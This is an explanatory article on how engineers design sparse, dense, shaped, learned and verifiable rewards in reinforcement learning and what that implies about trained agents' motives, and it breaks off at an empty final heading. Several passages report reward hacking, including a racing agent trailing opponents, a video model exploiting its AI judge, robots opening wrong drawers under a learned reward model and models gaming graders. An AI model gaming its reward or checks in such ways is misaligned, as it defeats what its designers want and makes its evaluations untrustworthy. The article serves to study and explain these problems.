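# Why Engineers Choose Sparse, Dense, Shaped, Learned and Verifiable Rewards, and What the Choices Imply about Agents' Motives

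## What a reward function is, and the ways its form can vary

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error rather than by being shown the correct move. The program tries something and receives a numerical score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go or race simulated cars, to control robots, and more recently to turn language models into assistants that answer questions and write software.

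The scores are *rewards*, and the rule that produces them is the *reward function*. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) points out that most research in the field assumes a meaningful reward already exists, when in practice a person has decided what good behaviour looks like and programmed a score for it.

### Learning from reward

The program that acts is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is its *environment*. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number, the *reward*. For a robot in a maze, the state might be the robot's position, the actions might be moves in four directions, and the reward might be 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. The agent picks actions using a *policy*, a rule (usually a neural network) that assigns a probability to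 each action in each state. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as a game or a drive.

Training pushes the policy towards a higher *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less. If the agent receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, an exit on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and an exit on the twentieth step about 0.14, so the best policy is a quick one. Set γ to 1 and every escape has a return of exactly 1, however long the robot wandered first. Nothing in training then favours the short route. A designer who wants speed without discounting can charge the robot 1 point for every step it spends inside. The designer wanted the same thing all along, a robot that gets out fast, and yet these details decide whether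 the best policy under the reward function is a fast one.

The simplest policy update involves one state and two actions, A and B. The program stores a number for each, H(A) and H(B), and chooses A with probability

π(A) = e^H(A) / (e^H(A) + e^H(B)).

Suppose the agent tries A and receives reward r. It adds α(r − r̄)(1 − π(A)) to H(A) and subtracts α(r − r̄)π(B) from H(B), where r̄ is the average reward so far and α sets the size of the step. Suppose also that A and B are equally likely, r̄ is 0.5 and α is 0.4. A reward of 1 then raises H(A) by 0.1 and lowers H(B) by 0.1, which takes the probability of A from 50% to about 55%. A reward of 0 would take it to about 45%, and a reward of 0.5 would change nothing.

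Engineers apply the same idea to the billions of adjustable weights in a large network. With language models, they often have the model attempt one problem several times and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) builds on this with a forecasting rule in which reward rises at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of rewards within a group. With one constant fitted on a single training run, the rule predicted how much each component of the reward would gain across 318 runs, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A second equation, borrowed from population genetics, uses how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning began and how large an advantage it has under the reward function to predict how far it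 will spread.

An agent can learn only from behaviour it tries, which is why *exploration* (trying actions that do not yet look best) matters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model starts with almost no chance of producing the right answer, so it may never produce one and never receive a signal to learn from. A separate difficulty is *credit assignment*, which means working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) give the example of a long drive, where much of what matters, such as whether the car arrived, becomes known only at the end, after minutes or hours of small decisions.

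*Reward hacking* occurs when an agent gets high reward in a way the designer did not intend. In a common version, the designer rewards progress towards a goal, and the agent learns to travel in circles, collecting reward for progress on each lap without ever reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues reasonably object that the term blames an agent that has correctly optimised a flawed function, but it remains in common use.

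### The task metric, the reward function and the motive

Discussions of reward tend to conflate three things. The *task metric* is the measure of success the designer cares about. The *reward function* produces the reward values used in training. The trained agent's *motive* is what its choices aim at, as shown by what it would do in situations where different aims lead to different choices.

The metric and the reward function sometimes coincide. The designers of AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, wanted it to win, and they gave it a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every move before that. Mathewson recounts a harder case, Sony AI's racing agent for the video game Gran Turismo. Its designers also wanted it to win, but they rewarded it for progress around the track and penalised it for leaving the course, hitting walls or losing traction. The agent learned to follow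 an opponent that was fast enough, which earned it plenty of progress reward without the risk of a collision but lost it the race. The designers then added a reward for overtaking.

The resulting agent's behaviour alone does not settle what its motive was. It may have been trying to make progress along the track, to avoid collisions, or to increase the score itself. To find out, one would have to put it in a situation where those aims would lead to different actions.

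Whether a network trained by reinforcement learning represents reward at all, let alone pursues it, is an empirical question. The field's standard language makes this easy to miss. The textbook definition by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which Mathewson quotes, describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximise a numerical reward signal", but this states the problem that training is meant to solve, not what the trained network pursues. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training implies about motives, sets out several rival answers. Some people expect powerful AI systems to pursue reward for its own sake, while others expect a patchwork of habits that fit particular contexts, or an almost arbitrary long-term goal. An agent with any of these motives could earn high reward in training, so all of these answers remain possible.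 According to a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

An older scheme from DeepMind is similar to this division. According to Analytics India Magazine, the company's researchers distinguished the ideal specification (the designer's wishes), the design specification (the blueprint engineers use) and the revealed specification (the behaviour that results). The first two correspond roughly to the metric and the reward function. Behaviour, however, is only evidence about motive, since several motives can produce the same behaviour.

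### Labels that answer different questions

Engineers call rewards sparse, dense, shaped, learned or verifiable. These labels refer to different properties, so several can apply to the same reward.

*Sparse* and *dense* describe how often a reward is informative. A sparse reward is zero except at rare events, typically success at the end. A dense reward is informative at most steps. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives both forms for an agent in state s that must reach a goal g. The sparse reward is 1 if s accomplishes g and 0 otherwise. The dense reward is −d(φ(s), ψ(g)), where φ and ψ map the state and goal into a common space and d is the distance between them, so every step closer raises the reward.

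The terms "sparse" and "dense" are used loosely, because a reward can be late without being rare. A win in Go comes only at the end, but every game has a winner. A full pass on a hard programming task can be both late and rare. *T1* (2026) reports this problem with an agent that works through a computer's command line. Under an all-or-nothing reward, its failed attempts all scored zero, including those that had met some of the task's requirements. The engineers switched to rewarding each assertion (an individual check within a test) that an attempt satisfied. They call the new reward dense, though it mainly gives a finer grade for the attempt as a whole.

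Rewards can be divided by purpose into *outcome* rewards, which measure something the designer wants, and *shaping* rewards, which are meant to guide learning. The line can be hard to draw when nobody has written down the true objective, but a useful test from Knox and colleagues is to ask what happens when the optimiser trades one term against another. Fuel cost and collisions both belong in a sensible measure of driving, and a policy that burns a little more fuel to avoid a crash has improved by that measure. By contrast, strong optimisation can increase a reward for staying in the centre of the lane while the driving as a whole gets worse.

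Finally, rewards differ in their source. A designer can write the reward by hand as a formula. A *reward model*, which is a trained network, can predict how people or an AI judge would rate the behaviour. A reward can also come from a program that checks the result against a fixed standard, and practitioners call this a *verifiable reward*. In *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to training language models on a small budget, Verma (2026) distinguishes the last two by what judges the output. Preference tuning uses a learned judge, while verifiable rewards use a program, such as a unit test (an automatic check on a piece of software) or an exact match with a known answer.

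Four familiar rewards come out as follows.

| Reward | How often informative | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A win in Go | Sparse: one number at the end of each game | Outcome | Automatically checked, under scoring rules that people chose |
| A bonus for nearing a goal | Dense: changes with almost every step | Shaping | Hand-written |
| A preference model's score for an answer | Once per answer, but graded, so nearly every answer gets an informative score | Outcome, as a prediction of people's ratings | Learned |
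| A passed unit test | Sparse if the whole task passes or fails; denser if each check pays | Outcome | Automatically checked |

Even the Go reward required a design decision. Rule sets for the game disagree in rare edge cases, and Mathewson notes that the developers had to adopt one that gives every finished position a computable score. The preference model is harder to classify because its reward comes late, like the Go reward, but is graded, like the bonus. It counts as an outcome reward because the designer wants answers that people rate highly, but the model only predicts those ratings, and the policy trains on its predictions even when they are wrong.

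Another combination is a dense shaping reward from a learned source, which *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) creates by adding a language model's judgements of an agent's progress to the ordinary success reward. Many reward functions are mixtures. The hand-written rewards that come with ManiSkill, a set of simulated robot tasks, typically combine a term based on distance with a bonus for success, as *RDA* (2026) describes. Each term in such a function has to be classified separately as outcome or shaping.

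Yu and colleagues instead sort rewards by whether they come from people or an AI model, whether they are extrinsic (tied to the task) or intrinsic (a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, for example), and whether engineers derive them from demonstrations, goals or preferences. This scheme is useful for building a reward, but less helpful for separating what the designer wants from what the designer rewards along the way. Any inference from reward to motive has to start from that separation.

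### The textbook advice and the pressures against it

In the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not their ideas of how to achieve it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give nearly the same advice in the standard text on artificial intelligence. Knox and colleagues summarize it as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". In chess, for example, capturing pieces usually helps a player win, but a program rewarded for captures may learn to take pieces and lose the game. Sutton and Barto would put knowledge about good play in the policy the agent starts with or in its initial *value function*, an estimate of the return to expect from each state. The agent can correct a mistaken hint there through experience, but a mistaken reward changes what it is learning to do.

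This advice is sound, but practitioners often don't follow it. Of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues surveyed, 13 used shaping. Practitioners do this mostly for practical reasons.

The most obvious consideration is learnability. A reward that matches the goal perfectly is of little use if the agent cannot learn from it with the computing time available. OpenAI trained a team of agents to play Dota 2, a complex team video game, on a weighted sum of signals chosen by experts on the game. It also tried a reward based only on wins and losses. According to an account quoted by Mathewson, the agent with this simpler reward "trained an order of magnitude slower" and partly stalled midway.

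Measurement also costs money. People are slow and inconsistent raters, and a hand-written formula takes expert labour. Automatic checks are cheap to run, but somebody has to build them first. *T1* could reward partial success only because its tasks came with enough separate checks, which a comparable collection lacked.

A robot that explores freely can damage its own motors or whatever is nearby, so designers penalize violent motion. The reward for Walker, a standard simulated task, combines rewards for survival and forward movement with a penalty for control effort. Nothing can break in a simulation, but on a physical robot such a penalty limits wear. Whether it then counts as shaping depends on what the owner cares about. An owner who pays for replacement motors will regard wear as part of the outcome, which makes the penalty part of the goal rather than shaping.

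A reward also has to be hard to game. People who build training environments for language models told Epoch AI, a research group, that models find ways to game their graders, and they consistently named robustness against this as a mark of quality. This is a reason to use strict checks of the final result, which leave less room for exploitation than a judge's impression. But strict checks are often the sparse rewards that are hardest to learn from.

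*Wan-R1* (2026) reports several of these pressures in one project, which trained a video-generating model to solve mazes. At first, a vision-language model judged whether each video solved the maze, and the video model learned to exploit the judge. Rewarding only complete success, or only an exact match with the best path, was harder to exploit but brought little improvement, because most attempts scored zero. Training was stable when the reward automatically measured how far each video had followed the correct path. This was possible because a program can compute the correct path through a maze, but many tasks have no correct answer that a program can compute.

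## Sparse rewards that pay only for success

Engineers often reward only complete success, even though this gave the maze-solving video model little to learn from. DeepMind's board-game programs learned from the result of each game, and some of the most reliable robot arms of 2025 learned mainly from a person pressing a key when the job was done. In every such case, something besides the reward had to make up for how little information it gave the agent.

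### Why engineers accept so little feedback

Engineers choose sparse rewards mainly because success is usually what they want. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward function which matches the task metric exactly is often sparse. Anything more elaborate gives the designer a chance to get it wrong. When the researchers asked 30 expert practitioners to write reward functions for a simple grid world, 53% wrote one whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they intended.

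Elaborate rewards also take work to design. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) cites a project in which a robot learned to stack one brick on another. The reward had five fairly complicated terms, which the designers had to weight carefully.

A reward for success alone also lets the agent find its own method. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, trained a robot at the company Physical Intelligence to plug in an Ethernet cable. Before reinforcement learning, the robot would approach the port, back off, readjust and try again, sometimes repeatedly. Afterwards it pushed the connector in with one fluid motion, and if that failed, it kept pressing and wiggled the connector, which nobody had demonstrated. Half of its insertions were faster than any by the people who had demonstrated the task by remote control. A reward for resembling the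 demonstrations would have discouraged both the wiggling and the extra speed.

Finally, sparse rewards give an agent less to exploit. If the Gran Turismo agent had been rewarded only for winning, it would have received no reward for trailing a fast opponent. An agent can still exploit the check that decides whether an attempt succeeded, and on robots this is a serious weakness.

### One success in a million attempts

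A task might require 20 binary choices in a row and give a reward of 1 if all of them are right and 0 otherwise. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. A simulator that runs 1,000 attempts a second would produce the first success after about 17 minutes on average. A robot that needs 30 seconds per attempt would take about a year. With 30 choices instead of 20, the robot would take about a thousand years, because each extra choice doubles the expected wait.

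Until the first success, the agent learns nothing from this practice. Every attempt earns the same reward, whether it includes 19 correct choices or none, so no action does better than average and the policy doesn't change. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 doesn't help, because the rewards are still all equal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a toy task. The program starts with a row of n bits and has to turn it into a target row by flipping one bit per step, receiving −1 at each step until the rows match. A standard algorithm solved the task only up to n = 13, where the row has 8,192 possible settings. At n = 40 the row has about a trillion, and bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states don't help because the program could only ever visit a tiny fraction of them.

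Even when successes arrive, they carry little information about which actions caused them. The simplest training methods respond to a win by making all the winner's moves more likely, including the blunders. These errors average out, but that can take a large number of games. Suppose a certain move lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 45%. To detect the effect of that one move by comparing games with and without it, a program would need about 800 of each before the difference was twice its standard error.

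Robots face the same difficulty because they make many decisions a second. The hard part of Xu and colleagues' tasks lasts 5 to 20 seconds, or 250 to 1,000 steps at 50 decisions a second. Two earlier methods that choose one action at a time failed to learn the Ethernet task because their value estimates did not carry the final reward back across so many steps. Xu and colleagues had the policy choose actions in blocks of ten, so the reward had to be carried back across only a tenth as many decisions.

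A better value function also helps. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, also at Physical Intelligence, trained a network to predict from camera images how many steps remain before the robot succeeds. When the robot makes a mistake, the predicted number rises at once, so training can penalize the actions just before the mistake without waiting for the episode to end. The reward stays sparse. However, the network needs some successes in its training data before it can predict them.

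### Self-play in board games

Board-game programs got informative results from the first day of training by playing against themselves. A beginner that plays only masters loses every game and, under the update rule, learns nothing. Against an opponent of equal strength, wins and losses are about equally likely, so a win-or-lose reward varies most. In self-play the opponent improves along with the program, which keeps the games roughly even.

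DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned this way without any human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. Its successor, AlphaZero, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), where a draw scored 0, halfway between a win and a loss. AlphaZero started from random play with no knowledge beyond the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs.

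AlphaZero relied on more than win-or-lose rewards and a suitable opponent. It trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go, generated using 5,000 specialised processors. Before each training move, the program also ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, and training pushed its move probabilities towards the moves this search favoured. The final result trained its estimate of who was winning, and that estimate guided the search. Each move therefore had its own training target, so credit assignment depended much less on the final result. This kind of search needs a perfect simulator. The rules of chess provide one, but nothing comparable exists for a robot handling a cable.

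### Turning failures into successes

Andrychowicz and colleagues found a remedy that needs no opponent. In their example, a hockey player shoots at a net and misses to the right. A standard algorithm records a failure. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so an algorithm can still learn from it how to hit that spot.

Hindsight experience replay turns this observation into an algorithm. The policy's input includes a goal, such as a target position for a box. After each episode, the program stores two copies of what happened, one with the original goal and one with a goal that the robot did reach, such as the box's final position. It recomputes the rewards for the second copy, which now contains a success. Because the policy takes the goal as input, practice at reaching accidental goals gradually makes it better at reaching the intended ones. With this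 method, the bit-flipping program solved rows of up to 50 bits instead of 13.

The team also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling, while the learning algorithm solved none of them without it. Rewards based on the distance between object and target failed on every task, with or without relabelling, although they might seem easier to learn from. One explanation the team offers is that these rewards penalize an arm that can't yet push accurately whenever it moves the box the wrong way. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all. This is evidence against the simple distance rewards they tried, but more carefully designed ones have worked elsewhere.

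Relabelling only works in tasks where nearly any outcome could have been the goal. If a wrong choice in the 20-choice task leaves a door locked, no other door has opened that could be relabelled as the goal. According to *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024), relabelling still relies on random exploration to reach the region of the real goals, and the chance of getting there falls exponentially with distance.

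### Starting from competence, or near the end

Engineers today most often deal with rare rewards by starting with an agent that already succeeds sometimes. If demonstrations raise the chance of each correct choice from 50% to 80%, an agent completes a task that requires 20 correct choices in a row about once in 87 attempts instead of once in a million. At 90%, it succeeds about once in eight attempts. Pretraining on text helps language models in the same way when they are later trained on right-or-wrong checks.

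A curriculum (a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty) can reduce the number of attempts an agent needs to succeed by luck. An agent that starts just before the last five choices succeeds by luck once in 32 attempts. Once it has mastered those, it can start ten choices from the end, where only five are new. With four such stages, the agent needs a little over a hundred attempts instead of a million, plus the practice needed to master each stage. This requires somebody to be able to place the agent near the end.

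Xu and colleagues did this on physical robots. For full tasks such as driving in a screw, the robots first practised only the critical phase, from starting positions that varied little, and then the whole task. Hindsight experience replay had needed similar help. Half of its lifting episodes started with the box already in the gripper, though placing some of the goals on the table was later found to work as well.

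### Robots trained on success labels

Recent robot systems combine these remedies. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot at Berkeley on tasks such as inserting computer memory and fitting a timing belt. The robot began with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person took over the controls when it got stuck. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, trained robots to fold towels, pour, unscrew and juice oranges, starting from policies that imitated human operators.

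| System | How success was detected | Practice per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues at Berkeley | Image classifier trained for each task | Mostly 1 to 2.5 hours; 6 hours for the timing belt | 100% on every task; imitation averaged 49.7% |
| Lei and colleagues | A person pressed a key | About 12 hours on average, after 1.8 hours of demonstrations | 100% over 1,000 trials; the better imitation policy averaged 67.8% |
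| Xu and colleagues | A person labelled each episode | 400 to 1,000 episodes, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data | From 20% to 65% on screw installation |

These results are impressive for so little practice, but each perfect score rests on few trials. Lei and colleagues spread their 1,000 trials over eight tasks and two versions of the policy, typically with 50 trials for each combination. Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. Perfect scores are also not typical. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports an average of 58.0% on five other tasks for an existing method that also learns from human interventions, and 82.5% for its own improved version after about an hour of training. People steered the robot for 47.1% of the steps under the older method and 32.3% under the new one, so the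 success label was far from the only guidance.

These systems relied mostly on sparse rewards, but the engineers also adjusted the rewards where success alone would have left the robots slow or jerky. Lei and colleagues added a small penalty for every time step and another for jerky motion. For one task, pushing a T-shaped block into position, they used a dense reward instead of success labels. The Berkeley team added a small penalty for each use of the gripper.

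### Whether a sparse reward is a neutral statement of the goal

Sparse rewards are roughly unbiased about method, because the designer specifies what counts as success but not how to achieve it. People sometimes defend sparse rewards as unbiased for this reason, but the defense is less convincing when applied to the goal, because "success" has to be turned into something that a person or a program can report.

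On a robot, a sparse reward usually comes from a success detector. Luo and colleagues at Berkeley typically collected 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which took about five minutes, and trained a classifier that was right more than 95% of the time. Even a detector that accurate can reward mostly failures early in training, when the robot rarely succeeds. If it wrongly passes 5% of failures and the robot succeeds once in 100 attempts, it will reward about six of those attempts, and five of them will be failures. Demonstrations help by making real successes more common, and the Berkeley team also collected extra examples of the classifier's mistakes.

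The designer also has to choose how sure the detector must be. The robots in *PAKT* (2026) receive a reward of 1 only when the classifier's score exceeds 0.85. A higher threshold would let through fewer false successes but miss more real ones. False successes are probably the worse error because, as *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out, they enter the training data as examples to copy. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) added errors to a detector that signaled when a robot should move on to its next command. A 10% error rate did no harm, but at higher rates false successes hurt performance drastically and missed successes hurt it moderately. These errors were independent from moment to moment, whereas a real detector that misreads a scene will probably keep misreading it.

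Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones, because training can amplify them. *Robometer* (2026), which introduces a general-purpose model for scoring robot behaviour, found that a rival model, RoboReward, often gave the maximum score to a robot that was handling the wrong object. Robometer had a similar flaw. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the Berkeley Luo and Xu) used Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward for a simulated robot that had to open the middle one of several drawers. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of which drawer was open, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. On a physical robot, training on Robometer's reward raised the rate of opening the wrong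 drawer from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

This happened because training reinforces attempts that score above average. Most of the untrained robot's failures achieved almost nothing and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored well above average, so it became more common, along with real success. The usual overall measure missed this problem. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but when the failure was a wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54%, barely better than chance. *TOPReward* (2026) reports 96.5% on the same kind of overall measure for a general vision-language model with no training as a detector, tested on 279 recorded attempts. That is progress, but a high overall score can still hide a weakness on the failures that matter, such as wrong drawers.

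Even with a perfect detector, designers must decide when to check for success and how strictly to define it. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted a push as successful if the box, which was 5 cm wide, was within 7 cm of the target at the end of the episode. In their bit-flipping task, they counted a match at any moment. *SOLE-R1* (2026) also counts success at any moment when evaluating its robots, so knocking a box across the target and off the table would count as a success. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), the robot must finish within a fixed time to earn its reward.

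Board games have cleaner rules, but those rules are still incomplete. Silver and colleagues cut off chess games that ran too long and scored them as draws. Their reward also made a guaranteed draw worth the same as an equal chance of winning or losing. In a tournament that awarded three points for a win and one for a draw, taking that chance would be better.

The discount factor can change which behaviour is best, though Booth and colleagues note that practitioners usually choose it to suit the learning algorithm. Suppose one way of inserting a plug takes 50 steps and works 80% of the time, while a careful way takes 100 steps and always works. With a reward of 1 for success and no discounting, the careful way is better, by 1 to 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.98, the value used for hindsight experience replay, the quick way is worth 0.8 × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.29, and the careful way 0.98¹⁰⁰,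 or about 0.13. The detector and the reward are the same, but the best policy now fails one time in five. The Berkeley team describes its objective as maximising the probability of success, but its formula includes a discount factor, so strictly, quick successes count for more than slow ones.

A designer who gives every failure a reward of 0 is also making a judgement, that all failures are equally bad. In Lei and colleagues' sparse-reward tasks, an episode earned 0 whether the operator stopped it early for safety or it ran out of time. Apart from small penalties for delay and jerkiness, the reward treated dangerous and harmless failures alike, though most robot owners would consider the dangerous ones worse. The designer could add a penalty for danger, but would then have to decide how many successes offset one dangerous failure. Even a flawless check of success doesn't determine what the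 agent learns to aim for, since agents have learned the wrong aim from sparse rewards that were accurate throughout training.

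## Dense rewards written by hand

To learn from sparse rewards, an agent needs evenly matched opponents, demonstrations or a starting policy that already succeeds sometimes. Engineers who lack these, or who want faster learning, often write a formula that gives the agent informative feedback at almost every step. The formula usually adds up several terms, sometimes more than 20, which engineers include for different reasons.

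### What dense terms are for

Some reward terms measure an outcome that builds up over time. A robot uses electricity at every step and its owner pays for all of it, so a small penalty per unit of energy is a running measurement of something the owner cares about.

Other terms are hints about how to succeed. A driving agent rewarded for staying near the lane centre soon learns to stay on the road, but staying centred is not the purpose of the trip.

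Engineers also add terms to keep behaviour within the limits of the hardware or the simulator. A penalty on jerky motion limits wear and stops the policy from relying on movements that only work in simulation, such as reversing a motor dozens of times a second.

A reward term that measures an outcome can still go wrong if the designer gives credit for partial completion. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a car for the proportion of its route it has covered. Suppose one car always stops halfway, while another completes half its trips and never starts the rest. Both average 50% progress and so earn the same average reward, but the researchers would much rather use the second as a taxi.

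### OpenAI Five's reward for Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five characters fight to destroy each other's main building. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that its designers wanted it to win but did not rely on a win-or-loss reward because of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which decisions led to a result. A game lasts about 45 minutes and the program acts 7.5 times a second, so each result follows about 20,000 decisions. Designers who knew the game chose signals that players generally regard as good, gave each a weight at the start of the project, and made only minor changes afterwards.

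| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5, plus up to 5 for damage to the enemy's main building | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | The hero |
| Gaining 1,000 experience points | 2 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |

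The designers penalized killing an enemy because a kill also brings gold and experience, which earn reward separately, and they thought the total was too high. A kill still earns a positive total after the penalty. The designers also made health more valuable when a hero had little left. When a hero loses the first half of its health, its reward falls by about 0.56, and when it loses the second half, by about 1.44.

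The designers then subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. OpenAI's note *Dota Reward Function*, posted by dfarhi (2018), gives two reasons. First, the subtraction stops the two teams from finding situations in which both do well. If the teams avoided each other and every hero collected 1,000 gold, each hero would earn 6 without the subtraction and nothing with it. Second, the subtraction rewards defence without a separate term for it. When a tower falls, the defenders lose as much as the attackers gain, so a team that saves its tower avoids a loss.

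Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so late events would have dominated training. To prevent this, the designers multiplied rewards by 0.6 for every ten minutes played, which cut the reward for 1,000 gold from 6 to about 1.3 after half an hour. In the final version, they exempted the reward for winning. They also made heroes share their rewards, using a setting called team spirit. In the 2018 version, it started at 0.2, so a hero that earned 1 kept 0.84 and each teammate received 0.04. It rose to 0.97, which gave all five almost equal shares. The designers cared about the team's success throughout, but early in training a hero learns more easily from rewards that depend on its own actions.

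The designers included one term so that the program would train on many different arrangements of heroes, not to encourage good play. During training, they assigned each hero to certain lanes of the map and penalized it for leaving them early in the game. At test time, they let every hero go anywhere.

The small-scale version that Berner and colleagues trained on wins and losses alone learned slowly but still reached a skill rating of 155, compared with 100 to 105 for a simple hand-programmed opponent and 254 for the version that beat the champions. The agent trained on results alone coordinated its late fights but played the opening less well, as one would expect if it is hardest to assign credit to decisions made long before the result.

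The comparison also shows how little winning contributed to training with the full reward. The usual version discounted future rewards over a horizon of about three minutes, so a win ten minutes away counted for about 4% of its value. For most of the game, that agent learned almost entirely from gold, health, towers and the other signals. It still became better at winning, presumably because the experts had chosen signals that correlate with winning. Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on a form of shaping that provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but acknowledged that this guarantee did not apply to it.

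### Teaching a humanoid to walk

For a walking robot, the basic outcome is easy to measure. An operator or a navigation program sends a command, such as "forward at 1 metre a second", and the reward depends on how closely the robot's speed v matches the commanded speed. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SSR* (a different Yu from the survey of reward models), use

exp(−(v − v_command)² / 0.25).

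A perfect match earns 1, and an error of half a metre a second earns about 0.37. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 metre a second earns about 0.02.

Speed alone leaves a lot open, however. A simulated robot might keep up by hopping, dragging its feet or making its motors vibrate. Designers have traditionally dealt with this by adding terms, often reaching 20 or more. Yu and colleagues use 20 for walking:

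- Two terms reward matching the commanded speed and turning rate.
- Five concern posture, such as the height of the body and how far the joints stray from a default position.
- Four discourage sudden changes in commands, fast joints and high torque.
- Three penalize exceeding the joints' limits on position, speed and torque.
- Six concern the feet, with penalties for hard landings, slipping, stumbling and keeping a foot in the air for more than 0.4 seconds, among other things.

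Trained networks supply two more rewards, one for safe footholds and one for resembling recorded human motion. The resulting robot climbs stairs, steps onto platforms up to 45 cm high and crosses gaps up to 90 cm wide.

Every weight in such a list affects the others. Trying three values for each of 20 weights, in every combination, would take about 3.5 billion training runs. Nine weights would take 19,683. Nobody searches this thoroughly, but the difference may explain why *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer than ten reward terms. The researchers added a term only if they found it necessary, and reused nearly the same set across two robots and several learning algorithms.

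| What the term rewards or penalizes | Why it is there | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded speed and turning rate | Drives the robot to walk at all | Outcome |
| Staying up, at each step | Encourages the robot not to fall | Outcome |
| Lifting the swinging foot to a suitable height | Guides the stepping motion | Hint |
| Leaning away from upright | Keeps the torso stable | Hint |
| Turned or crossing feet | Keeps the feet parallel and apart | Hint |
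| Straying from a default pose | Avoids extreme joint positions | Hint and protection |
| Changing motor commands abruptly | Smooths the motion | Protection |

The penalties start small and grow during training as the robot stays up longer. Early in training, the robot falls almost at once and has to try many clumsy movements before it finds a step that works. Full penalties at this stage would discourage those movements. Once the robot can walk, the stronger penalties refine its gait.

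With this recipe, Seo and colleagues trained policies in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card and transferred them to two models of physical humanoid robot. This is good evidence that a robot can learn to walk without 20 reward terms. It is weaker evidence that the short reward caused the speed, because the researchers compared learning algorithms and did not test the short reward against a long one. They also moved some of the design work from the reward to other parts of training. Episodes end when the torso touches the ground, mirrored training data encourages a symmetrical gait, and random pushes train the robot to keep its balance. Their robots walked on easier ground than the gaps and platforms that Yu and colleagues used.

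Training a robot for difficult ground often requires a sparse reward term alongside dense ones. A robot crossing stepping stones can learn whether a foothold was good only when the foot lands, while its gait terms change at every moment. *BeamDojo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the gait terms from outweighing the foothold penalty by training a separate value function for each. It uses these to calculate how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, rescales the two sets of results to the same spread, and then combines them. Yu and colleagues instead make the foothold reward dense. A network predicts where the swinging foot will land, so the robot receives feedback while it can still correct the step. Of all the components they tested, removing the foothold reward or the prediction reduced performance most.

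### Published rewards from commercial products

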